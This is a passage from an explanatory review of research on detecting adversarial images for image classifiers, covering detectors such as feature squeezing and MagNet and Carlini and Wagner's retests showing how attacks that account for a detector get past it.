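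Because the formula takes the sign of each gradient separately, larger gradients alone do not give either network more influence. Metzen and colleagues used a step size of α = 0.25 and found a small α essential. With that step size and σ = 0.3, a pixel value moves by 0.25 where the same change helps fool both networks. Where the two networks require opposite changes, it moves by only 0.25 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.1, in the direction that fools the classifier.

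On CIFAR-10, with no pixel value allowed to change by more than 1 step out of 255, the detector's accuracy fell close to chance and the classifier's fell below 30% at σ = 0.3 and σ = 0.4. Only images that fooled the classifier were counted, because otherwise an attacker with σ near 1 could have appeared to succeed by leaving the image unaltered.

To fix this, they trained the detector against this attack. During training, the program altered each image with probability 0.5 just before the detector saw it, using a fresh random σ and the detector's current gradients, so the attacks changed as the detector improved. Training settled down without careful tuning, although the detector could have kept forgetting old attacks while learning new ones. The resulting detector stayed above 70% accuracy at every σ.

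Accuracy recovered from chance to 70%, but that is still poor for a detector. If its errors are evenly split, it misses three attacks in ten and flags three natural images in ten. The test also used the same dynamic adversary that the detector had trained against. Metzen and colleagues gave two possible reasons for the improvement. Training may have left fewer images that fool both networks, or it may have left such images in irregular places that are hard to find by following gradients. If the second explanation is right, a better search could still find them.

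### From known attacks to unknown ones

The detectors were highly accurate on new images from the same attack, so the attacks tested must alter images in a fairly regular way. Many different changes can usually fool a classifier, and if an attack produced them erratically, a detector trained on one set of images would fail on the next. Metzen and colleagues linked the regularity to Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundaries. On this account, a detector may only need to detect that an image has moved off the natural data towards a nearby boundary.

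But the regularity might come from the attack program rather than from adversarial examples in general. The fast gradient sign method, for example, changes every pixel value by the same amount. Metzen and colleagues recognised the problem and suggested that an attacker could add randomness to make the changes less regular. If a detector also works on an attack it was not trained on, that is some evidence of a shared trace. However, most of the attacks in these tests follow the gradient of the same classifier's loss, so they may share patterns that a new attack would lack.

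Adding more attacks to the training set helps with those attacks, but it can't establish that the set is complete, and attackers can look for ones it lacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) state an informal theorem that, for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. They therefore regard tests against existing attacks as only a sanity check.

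Dynamic training is more promising because it searches for inputs that fool the detector instead of relying on the list. Later detectors have used the idea with more success. *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (2023) reports that its detector caught 50.67% of adversarial images when the attacker refined them against it for 20 steps, and 95.74% after five rounds of training on such images.

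Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, built the search into the training objective. They trained one detector h for each class k, to output 1 for natural images of that class and 0 for altered images of other classes:

minimise E[ max L(h(x + δ), 0) ] + E[ L(h(x′), 1) ]

Here x is an image from another class, x′ is a natural image of class k, and L is the detector's loss. The maximum runs over every change δ within a fixed limit, so the detector trains against the worst change the search can find. With a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the first two detectors had AUCs of about 0.92 and 0.95. Running the attack for 500 steps instead of 20 lowered both AUCs by less than 0.004. This is good evidence that the detectors withstand a longer search of the same kind.

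The maximum in the formula covers all changes within the limit, including those that no known attack would make. But Yin and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, a close relative of the basic iterative method, so the protection depends on how well that search finds the maximum. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences, including this one, and got around all of them with improved attacks.

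## Can changing an input slightly reveal that it is adversarial?

A trained detector needs examples of the attacks it should catch, so several groups looked for a test that needs none. They altered the input slightly, ran the classifier again and compared the two outputs. An attack that depends on a delicate pattern of changes may not survive the alteration, in which case the label should change back to the correct one. A natural image should keep its label.

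### Blurring an attack away

Li and Li took adversarial images that they had already detected, replaced each pixel with the average of the 3 by 3 square around it, and classified the results. The right class was among the network's five best guesses (top-5 accuracy) for 73.0% of the filtered images, up from almost 0% before filtering, compared with 86.5% for the original images. A 5 by 5 filter reached only 68.0%, probably because it also blurs away more of the picture. An earlier method that classifies a crop of the image reached 82.6%.

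Averaging works because an attack raises some pixel values and lowers others nearby. If the changes alternate between +0.03 and −0.03 in a checkerboard pattern, every 3 by 3 square holds five of one sign and four of the other, so its average changes by only about 0.003. The outline of a dog covers many pixels, so averaging mostly preserves it.

This experiment measured recovery, not detection. Using the filter as a detector would also require knowing how often it changes the label of a natural image. Carlini and Wagner later defeated ten methods, including blurring.

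Kurakin and colleagues had already measured how fragile different attacks are. Their destruction rate is the share of successful adversarial images that the network labels correctly after a transformation. With pixel changes of up to 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, adjusting brightness or contrast restored the correct label for fewer than 5% of fast-gradient and basic iterative images. Blur, noise and JPEG compression restored more, up to 80 or 90% for iterative attacks, but no transformation restored them all. Fast-gradient images were the most robust. Printing and photographing them restored the correct label for 12.5%, compared with 72.2% for an iterative attack aimed at the class the network considered least likely.

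*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) gives some theoretical support for this fragility. It proves that the adversarial examples near an image can fill an exponentially small part of the space, so a small, well-chosen change undoes them. It also concludes that random noise is very unlikely to restore the correct label. This is hard to reconcile with the measurements by Kurakin and colleagues, where noise was one of the more effective transformations, so the theory may not describe the attacks they used.

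### Feature squeezing

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) built a full detector on this idea, using three kinds of squeezer. A squeezer turns many slightly different images into the same image, which leaves an attacker fewer distinct images to choose from.

The first reduces the bit depth, the number of levels a pixel value can take. For a value x between 0 and 1 and a depth of i bits, the squeezed value is

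round(x · (2ⁱ − 1)) / (2ⁱ − 1)

At one bit, every pixel becomes black or white. This suits MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white. A pixel below 0.2 still becomes black after an attack adds 0.3 to it. One-bit squeezing raised the network's accuracy on images from the L∞ form of the Carlini-Wagner attack from 0% to 100%, while its accuracy on natural digits fell only from 99.43% to 99.33%.

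Rounding protects photographs less, because their pixel values are spread over the whole range. At five bits, neighbouring levels are 0.032 apart. If an attack adds 0.01 to every value, rounding removes the change in about two-thirds of them but increases it to 0.032 in the rest by pushing them to the next level, so the average change stays the same. On CIFAR-10, rounding to five bits raised accuracy across all attacks from 2.3% to only 20.6%.

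The second squeezer, median smoothing, replaces each pixel with the middle value in a small window. It removes isolated extreme pixels, such as those produced by attacks that alter a few pixels heavily. With a 2 by 2 window, it raised accuracy on adversarial CIFAR-10 images to 77.3% but lowered accuracy on natural ones from 94.8% to 89.3%. The third, non-local smoothing, averages each patch with similar patches elsewhere in the image, which cancels noise while preserving edges.

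The detector runs the classifier on the original image and on each squeezed version. If F(x) is the list of class probabilities and q ranges over the squeezers, the suspicion score is

s(x) = max over q of ‖F(x) − F(q(x))‖₁

The L1 distance ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between two lists. For two lists of class probabilities, it is twice the probability that moves from one class to another, so it runs from 0 to 2. Xu and colleagues took the maximum distance across squeezers because different squeezers undo different attacks.

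Here is an example with made-up probabilities for a natural picture of a cat and an altered copy:

| Image | Version | Cat | Dog | Deer | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Original | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.03 | – |
| Natural | Rounded | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Natural | Median | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Altered | Original | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.02 | – |
| Altered | Rounded | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
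| Altered | Median | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 1.56 |

The natural picture scores 0.24 and the altered one 1.56. With the CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.14, the detector flags only the altered picture. It could miss an altered picture that the network classifies less confidently. If the network gave "dog" 0.55 and "cat" 0.45 before squeezing, and 0.05 and 0.95 afterwards, squeezing would change the label but the score would be only 1.0.

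### How well squeezing worked

Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that no more than 5% of natural images in half of their data exceeded it, and tested it on the other half. They used up to eleven attacks per dataset, with 100 starting images each. The table shows the best combination of squeezers for each dataset. The detection rate counts only adversarial images that fooled the classifier.

| Dataset | Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | AUC |
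|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0029 | 98.2% | 4.0% | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.1402 | 84.5% | 4.9% | 0.957 |
| ImageNet | 1.2128 | 85.9% | 8.3% | 0.942 |

Xu and colleagues set the threshold without using adversarial images, but they chose the combinations by how well each detected these attacks, so the method depended partly on knowledge of them.

The thresholds show how much harder detection is on photographs. Squeezing moves more than 0.15% of the probability between classes for about 5% of natural digits, but more than 57% for about 5% of natural CIFAR-10 images.

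The averages also don't show that, surprisingly, the detector did worst on CIFAR-10 against the oldest and crudest of three attacks. It caught only 21% of images from the fast gradient sign method, compared with 55% from the basic iterative method and at least 98% from every form of the Carlini-Wagner attack. Xu and colleagues suspected that their squeezers could undo only small changes. The average fast-gradient change was three times as long as that of the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack. The photographs by Kurakin and colleagues are also consistent with this explanation.

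If that is right, an attacker can get past the detector just by making larger changes. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* independently retested feature squeezing, again with attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. Feature squeezing caught 94.6% of adversarial images on MNIST, but 43.9% on CIFAR-10, 35.1% on SVHN and 28.6% on Tiny-ImageNet, with about 5% false positives. Against the basic iterative method with changes of up to 16 on CIFAR-10, it caught 0.3%. Squeezing changed the network's wrong predictions for those images less than its predictions for natural images. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports the same weakness.

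### MagNet

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) replaced fixed filters with autoencoders, networks trained to turn an image into an internal code and rebuild the image from that code. Meng and Chen trained theirs only on natural images. They assumed that an autoencoder learns to rebuild images on the manifold of natural images accurately and to pull images near the manifold towards it.

MagNet's first detector measures the reconstruction error, the distance between an image and its rebuilt version:

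E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖

Here ae(x) is the autoencoder's output. A large error suggests that the image lies far from the manifold. Meng and Chen used both L1 and L2 distances on MNIST, because L2 is more sensitive to a few large differences and L1 to many small ones. They set each MNIST detector's threshold so that it flagged at most 0.1% of natural images.

An image very close to the manifold has a small error, so for CIFAR-10 they added a detector that compares predictions, much as feature squeezing does. If P and Q are the class probabilities for the image and its rebuilt version, and M is their average, the score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

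JSD(P, Q) = ½ · Σ P · log(P/M) + ½ · Σ Q · log(Q/M)

The divergence between the two predictions is zero when they agree and grows as they differ. Softmax can hide a difference in the logits, though. With two classes, logits of 20 and 0 give the first class a probability of almost exactly 1, and logits of 10 and 0 give it 0.99995. Meng and Chen therefore divided the logits by a temperature T before applying softmax. With T = 10, the two probabilities become 0.88 and 0.73, which the detector can tell apart. They used two detectors, with temperatures of 10 and 40.

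If no detector objects, MagNet passes the rebuilt image to the classifier instead of the original. This step, which Meng and Chen called the reformer, is meant to correct the small changes that the detectors miss. On CIFAR-10, they varied the confidence κ of the Carlini-Wagner attack from 0 to 100. The reformer corrected most low-confidence images, and the detectors rejected most high-confidence ones. Performance dipped at intermediate confidence levels but stayed above 80%.

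The next table gives the share of attacked images that the system either rejected or labelled correctly. For the first two attacks, it shows the weaker of the settings tested.

| Attack | MNIST, no defence | MNIST, MagNet | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 96.8% | 100% | 46.0% | 99.9% |
| Basic iterative, L2 | 86.7% | 99.2% | 18.4% | 76.3% |
| DeepFool, L∞ | 19.1% | 99.4% | 4.5% | 93.4% |
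| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 0% | 99.5% | 0% | 93.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L∞ | 0% | 99.8% | 0% | 83.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L0 | 0% | 92.0% | 0% | 77.5% |

MagNet lowered accuracy on natural images from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. The MNIST result in the first row is nearly uninformative, because the attack changed each pixel value by only 0.005 and the undefended classifier still classified 96.8% of the attacked images correctly.

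These figures include the reformer's corrections, so they are not detection rates. Xu and colleagues compared MagNet's detectors alone with feature squeezing at equal false positive rates. On MNIST, with a false positive rate of 0.40%, MagNet detected 95.6% of successful adversarial images and feature squeezing 78.8%. On CIFAR-10, with a rate of 1.28%, MagNet detected 50.5% and feature squeezing 61.9%. In the later retest, which used only reconstruction error, detection rates were 78.7% on MNIST, 40.4% on SVHN, 10.1% on CIFAR-10 and 1.2% on Tiny-ImageNet, where the false positive rate was 0.9%. Reconstruction error alone is therefore nearly useless for detecting small changes to varied photographs.

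### Choosing the autoencoder at random

An attacker who knows the autoencoder can attack it and the classifier together as one longer network. According to *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016), an earlier autoencoder removed adversarial noise well, but the autoencoder and classifier together were easier to fool than the classifier alone. Meng and Chen found that an attack on the combined network fooled their own reformer every time.

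Their answer was to keep the attacker guessing. They trained eight autoencoders together, with a cost that rewards each for rebuilding the image accurately and for differing from the others:

Σ MSE(x, aeᵢ(x)) − α · Σ MSE(aeᵢ(x), average of all eight outputs)

MSE is the mean squared difference between two images, and α, here 0.2, is the weight given to the differences. MagNet then picks one of the eight autoencoders at random as the reformer.

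Meng and Chen made CIFAR-10 images to fool one of MagNet's eight autoencoders. Accuracy was practically 0% when the images were classified through that autoencoder, above 90% through a different one, and 80 to 82% through one chosen at random. The last figure is to be expected, because the attacker guesses the right autoencoder one time in eight and otherwise fails more than 90% of the time. The test used the Carlini-Wagner attack at confidence 0, which makes images that transfer poorly, and nobody tried to fool all eight autoencoders at once. Other researchers later circumvented MagNet.

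### Fragile spots and distant ones

Detectors based on layer statistics check whether an input's activations look unusual, whereas feature squeezing tests whether the prediction stays stable when the input is changed slightly, and needs only the classifier's output. The dropout test by Feinman and colleagues is similar, but disturbs the network instead of the image. MagNet combines both approaches. Its reconstruction error measures an input's distance from natural images, though in pixels rather than activations, and its divergence score measures the prediction's stability.

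An attack that stops just past a decision boundary tends to produce images that are fragile but close to natural images, while one that continues deep into the wrong class tends to produce images that are far from natural ones but not fragile. The retest on CIFAR-10 is consistent with this. The density and uncertainty detector caught nearly all of the basic iterative images on which feature squeezing failed. On images from the L∞ Carlini-Wagner attack, feature squeezing caught 56% and the density and uncertainty detector caught 21%. The density and uncertainty detector had the advantage of training on each attack in turn, but that alone would not explain why it did worse on the Carlini-Wagner images.

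*Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019) found a similar split between the two methods that alter or rebuild the image. Feature squeezing detected Carlini-Wagner images well but fast-gradient and projected-gradient ones poorly, and MagNet showed the opposite pattern.

A slight change may also flip the label of a natural image that lies near the decision boundary, such as a blurry photograph that could show a cat or a dog. Stability tests therefore raise false alarms on the images that are hardest for the classifier. They remain in use, and *GraphRectify* (2026) lists checks with bit-depth reduction and smoothing as a family of detectors.

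## How well do the detectors work against a stronger attack that ignores them?

In their 2017 survey, Carlini and Wagner retested ten defences from seven of the papers described so far. They began with zero-knowledge attacks, which target only the classifier and are therefore the easiest to detect. They used the L2 version of their own attack, which finds much smaller changes than the older methods. On their MNIST network, the changes had an average L2 length of 2.05, while a fast gradient step with ε = 0.275 can reach 7.7. On CIFAR-10, the average was 0.169. Spread evenly, that is about 0.003 per pixel value, less than one step on the 0 to 255 scale.

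Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 classifier was a 32-layer ResNet with 91.5% accuracy and the same design that Metzen and colleagues had used. Seven of the ten defences had no public code, so they rebuilt those seven. Their attack used no knowledge of the defence, but if a detector had to learn from adversarial images, they trained it on images from that attack and tested it on new ones.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
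|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues, extra class | 98.5% detected | 70% detected with 40% false positives |
| Gong and colleagues, separate network | 98% detected | 70% detected with 40% false positives |
| Metzen and colleagues, inner-layer detector | not tested | 81% detected with 28% false positives |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel, late pixel components | detected | no detectable difference |
| Li and Li, first stage of the cascade | 62% detected with 37% false positives | 56% detected with 40% false positives |
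| Grosse and colleagues, discrepancy test | no difference found with 100 images | no difference found with 10,000 images |
| Feinman and colleagues, density | detected | density rose in 80% of cases |
| Feinman and colleagues, dropout | 75% detected | 95% detected |
| Li and Li, blur | 80% no longer misclassified | no figure given |

The tenth defence, by Bhagoji and colleagues, has no detection rate because it changes the classifier instead of flagging inputs. Carlini and Wagner judged six of the ten defences to be significantly less effective than believed against stronger attacks that ignore them, though not completely broken.

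They recommend that researchers report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, but most of their own figures are for much higher rates. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, the inner-layer detector would catch about 19% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images at 1% false positives, and the two other trained detectors would catch about 6%. The first stage of the cascade would catch about 5% on MNIST and 3% on CIFAR-10.

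The inner-layer detector had caught 99% of images from the fast gradient sign and saliency-map attacks, so its performance depended heavily on the attack. Carlini and Wagner found the detector hard to train on their own attack, and the results were sensitive to the settings. They tried larger detectors, other layers and several detectors at once, but nothing worked substantially better. A better training method might still have improved on 81%, but that figure is far from good enough for a usable detector.

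The discrepancy test also detected the older fast gradient sign and saliency-map attacks, with p-values below 0.001 on sets of 50 MNIST images. It did not detect the stronger attack on CIFAR-10, even with the entire test set. Carlini and Wagner argued that a simple test on pixel values is unlikely to detect changes as slight as those the attack makes.

### The black border of MNIST digits

Hendrycks and Gimpel's method detected the attack on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner measured the average size of the coefficient along each principal component for natural and adversarial digits. The averages matched along the first components and differed sharply along the last, as Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported.

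The cause was the way MNIST was made. Its creators centred smaller images of digits on a 28 by 28 grid, which left a black border. The top two rows are black in 99.9% of the images, and the outermost columns are almost always black too. Since these pixels hardly vary, they dominate the last principal components. The last 74 of the 784 components account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training images, and even that comes from rounding errors.

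Hendrycks and Gimpel's score for MNIST used the components from the 700th onwards, 85 in all, so 74 of them were of this kind. Dividing by such a small standard deviation magnifies any change. If the total variance of the digits is 50, the standard deviation along one of these components is below 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁵, so a change of 0.001 along it moves the image by more than 100 billion standard deviations.

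Existing attacks often made border pixels slightly brighter than black because they had no constraint against doing so. Checking whether the border is black would expose such images, but an attacker could avoid both tests by leaving the border alone. Carlini and Wagner saw a much smaller difference among the first 710 components, and only a slight one between the 700th and the 710th.

They found no detectable difference on CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no black border. Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported AUCs of 1.000 and 0.928 on CIFAR-10, but with cruder attacks. The retest did not repeat their test exactly, because it compared averages over many images instead of scoring each one. However, a strong trace would normally show up in those averages too.

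### Does the attack raise or lower density?

The two groups got opposite density results on CIFAR-10. Both compared each adversarial image with its original, but they used different forms of the Carlini-Wagner attack and different networks.

| | Feinman and colleagues | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the attack | L0, few pixels changed heavily | L2, nearest adversarial example |
| Average L2 distortion | 2.70 | about 0.17 |
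| Network | 12-layer convolutional network | 32-layer ResNet |
| Accuracy on natural images | 82.6% | 91.5% |
| Effect on density | fell in 92.4% of cases | rose in 80% of cases |

The 16-fold difference in distortion doesn't seem to explain the different results. A large change might push an image away from all the training images while a small one might not, but the other attacks that Feinman and colleagues tried don't fit this pattern. Their basic iterative attack that stopped at the boundary had an average distortion of only 0.48, and density still fell in 76.4% of cases. The fast gradient sign method had an average distortion of 2.74, almost the same as the L0 attack, but density fell in only 70.1% of cases.

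The network may therefore matter more than the size of the change. The kernel bandwidth and the place where each attack leaves an image among the activations could also have differed. Neither group ran the other's attack on its own network, so their results can't separate these causes.

Density can rise because the original and the altered image are compared with different training images. A picture of an unusual cat may have a low density among the cat images, and its altered copy may have a high density among the dog images. This doesn't explain why density rose for four in five images. Carlini and Wagner left open why density worked so well on MNIST and not at all on CIFAR-10.

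A detector that flags low densities would probably do worse than guessing against their attack. The defender could reverse the test and flag high densities, but would then miss most of the images that Feinman and colleagues made. Dropout uncertainty had the same problem, since it rose under some attacks and fell under others.

### Which images does the cascade reject?

In their retest, Carlini and Wagner describe a different decision rule for Li and Li's cascade from the one in the original paper. In both the preprint and the conference version, the cascade flags an image only if every stage flags it, and the error-rate formulas agree with this. According to Carlini and Wagner, the cascade accepts an image only if every stage accepts it and "rejects it if any do".

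The choice of rule greatly changes the error rates. Suppose that a cascade has five independent stages, each with the 62% detection rate and 37% false positive rate of the first stage in the MNIST retest.

| Rule | Natural images flagged | Adversarial images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if all five stages flag | 0.7% | 9% |
| Flag if any stage flags | 90% | 99% |

With these stages, Li and Li's rule gives few false alarms but misses most attacks, while the other rule flags nearly everything. Carlini and Wagner reported false positive rates of 92% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10 for the whole cascade. Li and Li's rule cannot produce those rates if the first stage flags only 37% or 40% of natural images, because later stages can only clear more of these images.

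An early version of the retest also reports that the cascade detected 8% of adversarial images on MNIST and 1% on CIFAR-10. These figures fit neither rule. If any stage could reject an image, the cascade would catch at least the 62% or 56% that its first stage catches. The figures look more like the share of images that every stage judges correctly. With eight stages like the first one on CIFAR-10, that share would be 0.6⁸, or 1.7%, for natural images and 0.56⁸, or 1.0%, for adversarial ones, which would match the reported 98% false positive rate and 1% detection rate. The final version gives only the false positive rates.

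The confusion may come from an ambiguous sentence in the preprint. Li and Li wrote that the first layer could determine more than 80% of normal examples "with 0% false positives". They seem to have meant that it could clear those images without clearing any adversarial ones. Carlini and Wagner restated this as a true positive rate of 80% with no false positives, which would normally mean catching 80% of attacks without a false alarm. It would make sense to reject an image as soon as a stage like that flagged it.

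The descriptions in the papers aren't enough to determine which rule the program used in the retest followed. Carlini and Wagner released their code through the page *Breaking Neural Network Detection Schemes*.

The first-stage figures remain valid because they do not depend on how the stages are combined. They correspond to an accuracy of 62.5% on a balanced set of MNIST images and 58% on CIFAR-10. But a full cascade can be far more accurate than its first layer alone, as it was in Li and Li's own AlexNet experiments. The retest therefore shows that the first layer carries little information about this attack on small images, but it does not show how well the cascade would perform as Li and Li designed it.

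### The missing ImageNet test

Carlini and Wagner did not test on ImageNet, the dataset for which Li and Li had built their detector. They argued that ImageNet is strictly easier to attack and strictly harder to defend. Changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value can change the label a classifier gives an ImageNet image, whereas CIFAR-10 needs changes about three times as large and MNIST about ten times as large. They expected that a defence which failed on the smaller images would also fail on ImageNet.

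That argument is good for classifiers but weaker for a detector that treats each image as a large sample. The first layer of VGG-16 yields 50,176 locations per photograph, compared with 1,024 for the first layer of the CIFAR-10 ResNet. If the locations were independent, an average over the smaller sample would be seven times as noisy. But a smaller change is harder to detect, so ImageNet could be easier or harder for such a detector.

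In an experiment in their supplement, Li and Li trained a cascade on DeepFool images made for ResNet-50, a 50-layer ImageNet network, and tested it on 2,000 new DeepFool images and 2,000 natural ones. Using only the first three layers, it had an AUC above 0.90. DeepFool makes very small changes, so this suggests that a small change is not enough to hide an attack from these statistics in a large photograph. But the cascade was trained on the same attack, so the result may not hold for the Carlini-Wagner attack.

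### Detectors that still caught the attack

On MNIST, the two detectors trained on whole images still worked well. Grosse and colleagues' network flagged 98.5% of the adversarial digits and labelled about half of the rest correctly, so fewer than 1% of the attacks succeeded. Both detectors also generalised to attack settings they had not been trained on, at least for handwritten digits. Carlini and Wagner found that the detectors recognised targeted attacks after training only on untargeted ones, and high-confidence examples after training only on low-confidence ones.

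Blurring was also partly effective. It stopped 80% of low-confidence adversarial images from being misclassified, and an attacker had to triple the distortion to keep high-confidence images misclassified after blurring. Like Li and Li's own blurring experiment, this test measured how well blurring restores correct classification, not how well it detects adversarial images.

Dropout uncertainty did best on CIFAR-10, where it caught 95% of the adversarial images. On MNIST, it caught 96% of images from the older attacks, with fewer than 1% false positives, but only 75% from the stronger attack. According to the early version of the retest, the MNIST images were high-confidence examples, which fits the earlier finding that running an attack further can lower uncertainty. Carlini and Wagner gave no false positive rate for the 95% result, so it is unclear how many natural photographs the detector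 would also have rejected.

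## How does an attacker who knows the detector avoid it?

In those tests, the attack targeted only the classifier and did not try to control the detector's score. An attacker who knows what the detector measures can target that score too, because it depends on the same pixels as the classifier's label. Some evidence of how far this can go was published before most of the detectors.

### Copying another image's activations

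Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, altered photographs so that their activations matched those of completely different photographs. They posted a first version in November 2015, before Hendrycks and Gimpel or Li and Li had published their detectors. Their method starts from a source image s, which the attacker alters, and a guide image g, whose activations the attacker wants to copy. If φ(x) stands for the activations of a chosen layer, the altered image x′ is the solution of

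minimise ‖φ(x′) − φ(g)‖² such that ‖x′ − s‖∞ < δ

This formula doesn't use class labels, but when the researchers matched the last hidden layer of an ImageNet network called CaffeNet, the network labelled the altered image as the guide's class for 95 of 100 random pairs, and never as the source's class. They allowed each pixel value to change by up to 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, and nobody could see the guide in the result.

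The altered image matched the guide closely in the late layers but only loosely in the early ones. In the last hidden layer, the average distance from the altered image to the guide was 12% of the distance from the source to the guide. When the attack targeted the second convolutional layer instead, this ratio was 66%.

Sabour and colleagues also checked whether the copied activations looked natural. They fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the activations of 15 natural images near the guide and measured how well other images fitted it. The altered images fitted about as well as natural neighbours of the guide. Adversarial images made by the L-BFGS attack, which aims only to change the label, fitted poorly when the researchers ran the same check around each one's nearest natural neighbour. They tested no detector, but one that only checked whether these activations were normal for the predicted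 class would have found little unusual in the altered images.

The method did not always work on handwritten digits and low-resolution images. Some of them needed changes so large that the guide became visible. Part of the reason may be that a small image gives the attacker fewer pixels to change. CaffeNet takes in 154,587 pixel values, far more than the 4,096 activations the attacker wants to control, while an MNIST digit has only 784 pixels.

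Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, replaced the slow L-BFGS optimiser with repeated gradient steps and let the target be any list of activations, rather than only those of one guide image. They attacked face recognition systems that identify a person by the distance between a photograph's activations and a stored average. These systems were easier to fool than the complete network that produced the activations. An attacker facing a density detector could likewise aim for the middle of the activations that natural images of the wrong class produce.

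### Adding the detector to the objective

Copying a whole layer is usually more than an attacker needs, because most detectors reduce an image to a single score. Suppose that a detector flags x′ when its score D(x′) is above zero. The attacker then wants to

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² such that the label is t and D(x′) < 0

The detector has added one condition to the original problem. Gradient descent cannot handle such conditions directly, so Carlini and Wagner turned both into penalties:

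minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · (ℓ(x′) + ℓ_D(x′))

Here ℓ is the usual penalty for missing the target class, and ℓ_D is positive while the detector flags the image. The rest of the Carlini-Wagner attack stays the same, so the attacker's main task is to find a suitable ℓ_D for each detector.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, a paper that first appeared at a conference in 2013, had already added a density term to an attack on classifiers that detect malicious PDF files. A classifier behaves unpredictably where there are few training examples, so they used the term to steer the attack's search towards regions full of legitimate files, not to evade a density detector. The same term would also have worked against the detector that Feinman and colleagues proposed in 2017.

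**The extra class.** An attack on Grosse and colleagues' network needs no new penalty. The outlier class adds one more logit, and ℓ already compares the target class with every other class. Carlini and Wagner ran their unmodified attack on this network, and it succeeded every time. The average distortion on MNIST rose from 2.05 to 2.26.

**A separate detector.** Gong and colleagues' detector is a different network, so the attack has to join the two. Write Z_F for the classifier's logits and Z_D for the detector's, which is positive when the detector considers an image adversarial. With N ordinary classes, the combined function G has N + 1 outputs:

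G(x)ᵢ = Z_F(x)ᵢ for i ≤ N

G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (Z_D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z_F(x)ⱼ, where the index n + 1 stands for the extra class

Suppose the target class has the largest logit, 12. If Z_D is 0.5, the extra output is 1.5 × 12 = 18, so G puts the image in the adversarial class and the attack has to continue. If Z_D falls to −0.25, the extra output is 0.75 × 12 = 9, so G chooses the target class. As long as the largest logit is positive, G chooses the adversarial class exactly when the detector would flag the image. The attack can therefore treat G as an ordinary classifier. The attack succeeded every time against Gong and colleagues' detector, with an average distortion of 2.31.

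The same function defeated Metzen and colleagues' detector on CIFAR-10, where the average distortion rose by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227. Spread evenly over the image, a distortion of 0.227 changes each pixel value by about 0.004, roughly one step on the 0 to 255 scale. Carlini and Wagner trained this detector without a dynamic adversary, so the result does not show how the hardened version would have fared.

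**Density.** For Feinman and colleagues' density score K, the penalty was

ℓ_D(x′) = max(−log K(x′) − ε, 0)

where ε is the median of −log K over the training images. The attack ran in two phases. It first found an ordinary adversarial example, which the detector usually caught. It then started from that example and minimised the full objective, with a new value of c. Splitting the search meant that a single c did not have to suit both tasks.

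This raised the average distortion on MNIST to 3.81, where people can begin to notice the changes. The figure probably overstates the protection, because ε is the median, so the attack continued until the image had a higher density than half of the training images. A detector with that threshold would reject about half of all natural digits, and one with a tolerable false positive rate would have accepted the image sooner. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary attack already raised density in most cases, so Carlini and Wagner saw no need for a special one.

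Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector uses only the late principal components of the pixels. An attacker can restrict the changes to the first k components, which leaves every later coefficient as it was. If k stops short of the components that the detector uses, the altered image gets exactly the same score as the original. Carlini and Wagner made such images and confirmed that the detector did not flag them.

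Their test of Bhagoji and colleagues' defence suggests how much this restriction hinders an attacker. They trained 26 fully connected networks on between 9 and 784 components of MNIST. The hardest to fool used 25 components and required nearly three times as much distortion as the one that used all 784. But an ordinary convolutional network was even harder to fool, and more accurate. They also found that a convolutional network given images rebuilt from their leading components was no more robust than one given the original images. So giving up the late components seems to hinder an attacker very little against the kind of network that people actually use on images.

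**Blurring** an image by averaging each 3 by 3 square is the same as adding a convolutional layer whose nine weights are all 1/9. An attacker who knows about the blur puts this layer in front of the classifier and attacks the longer network, F(blur(x)). On average, this took no more distortion than attacking the classifier without the blur, while an attacker who did not know about the blur had to triple the distortion to keep images misclassified. The informed attacker avoids that increase because the search can choose changes that survive averaging. For example, a checkerboard of +0.03 and −0.03 almost vanishes under the filter, but a patch in which every pixel rises by 0.03 passes through unchanged.

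| Defence | Dataset | Average distortion without it | With it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues, extra class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 10% |
| Gong and colleagues, separate network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | 13% |
| Feinman and colleagues, density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 86% |
| Li and Li, blur | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.05 | none |
| Metzen and colleagues, inner-layer detector | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 34% |

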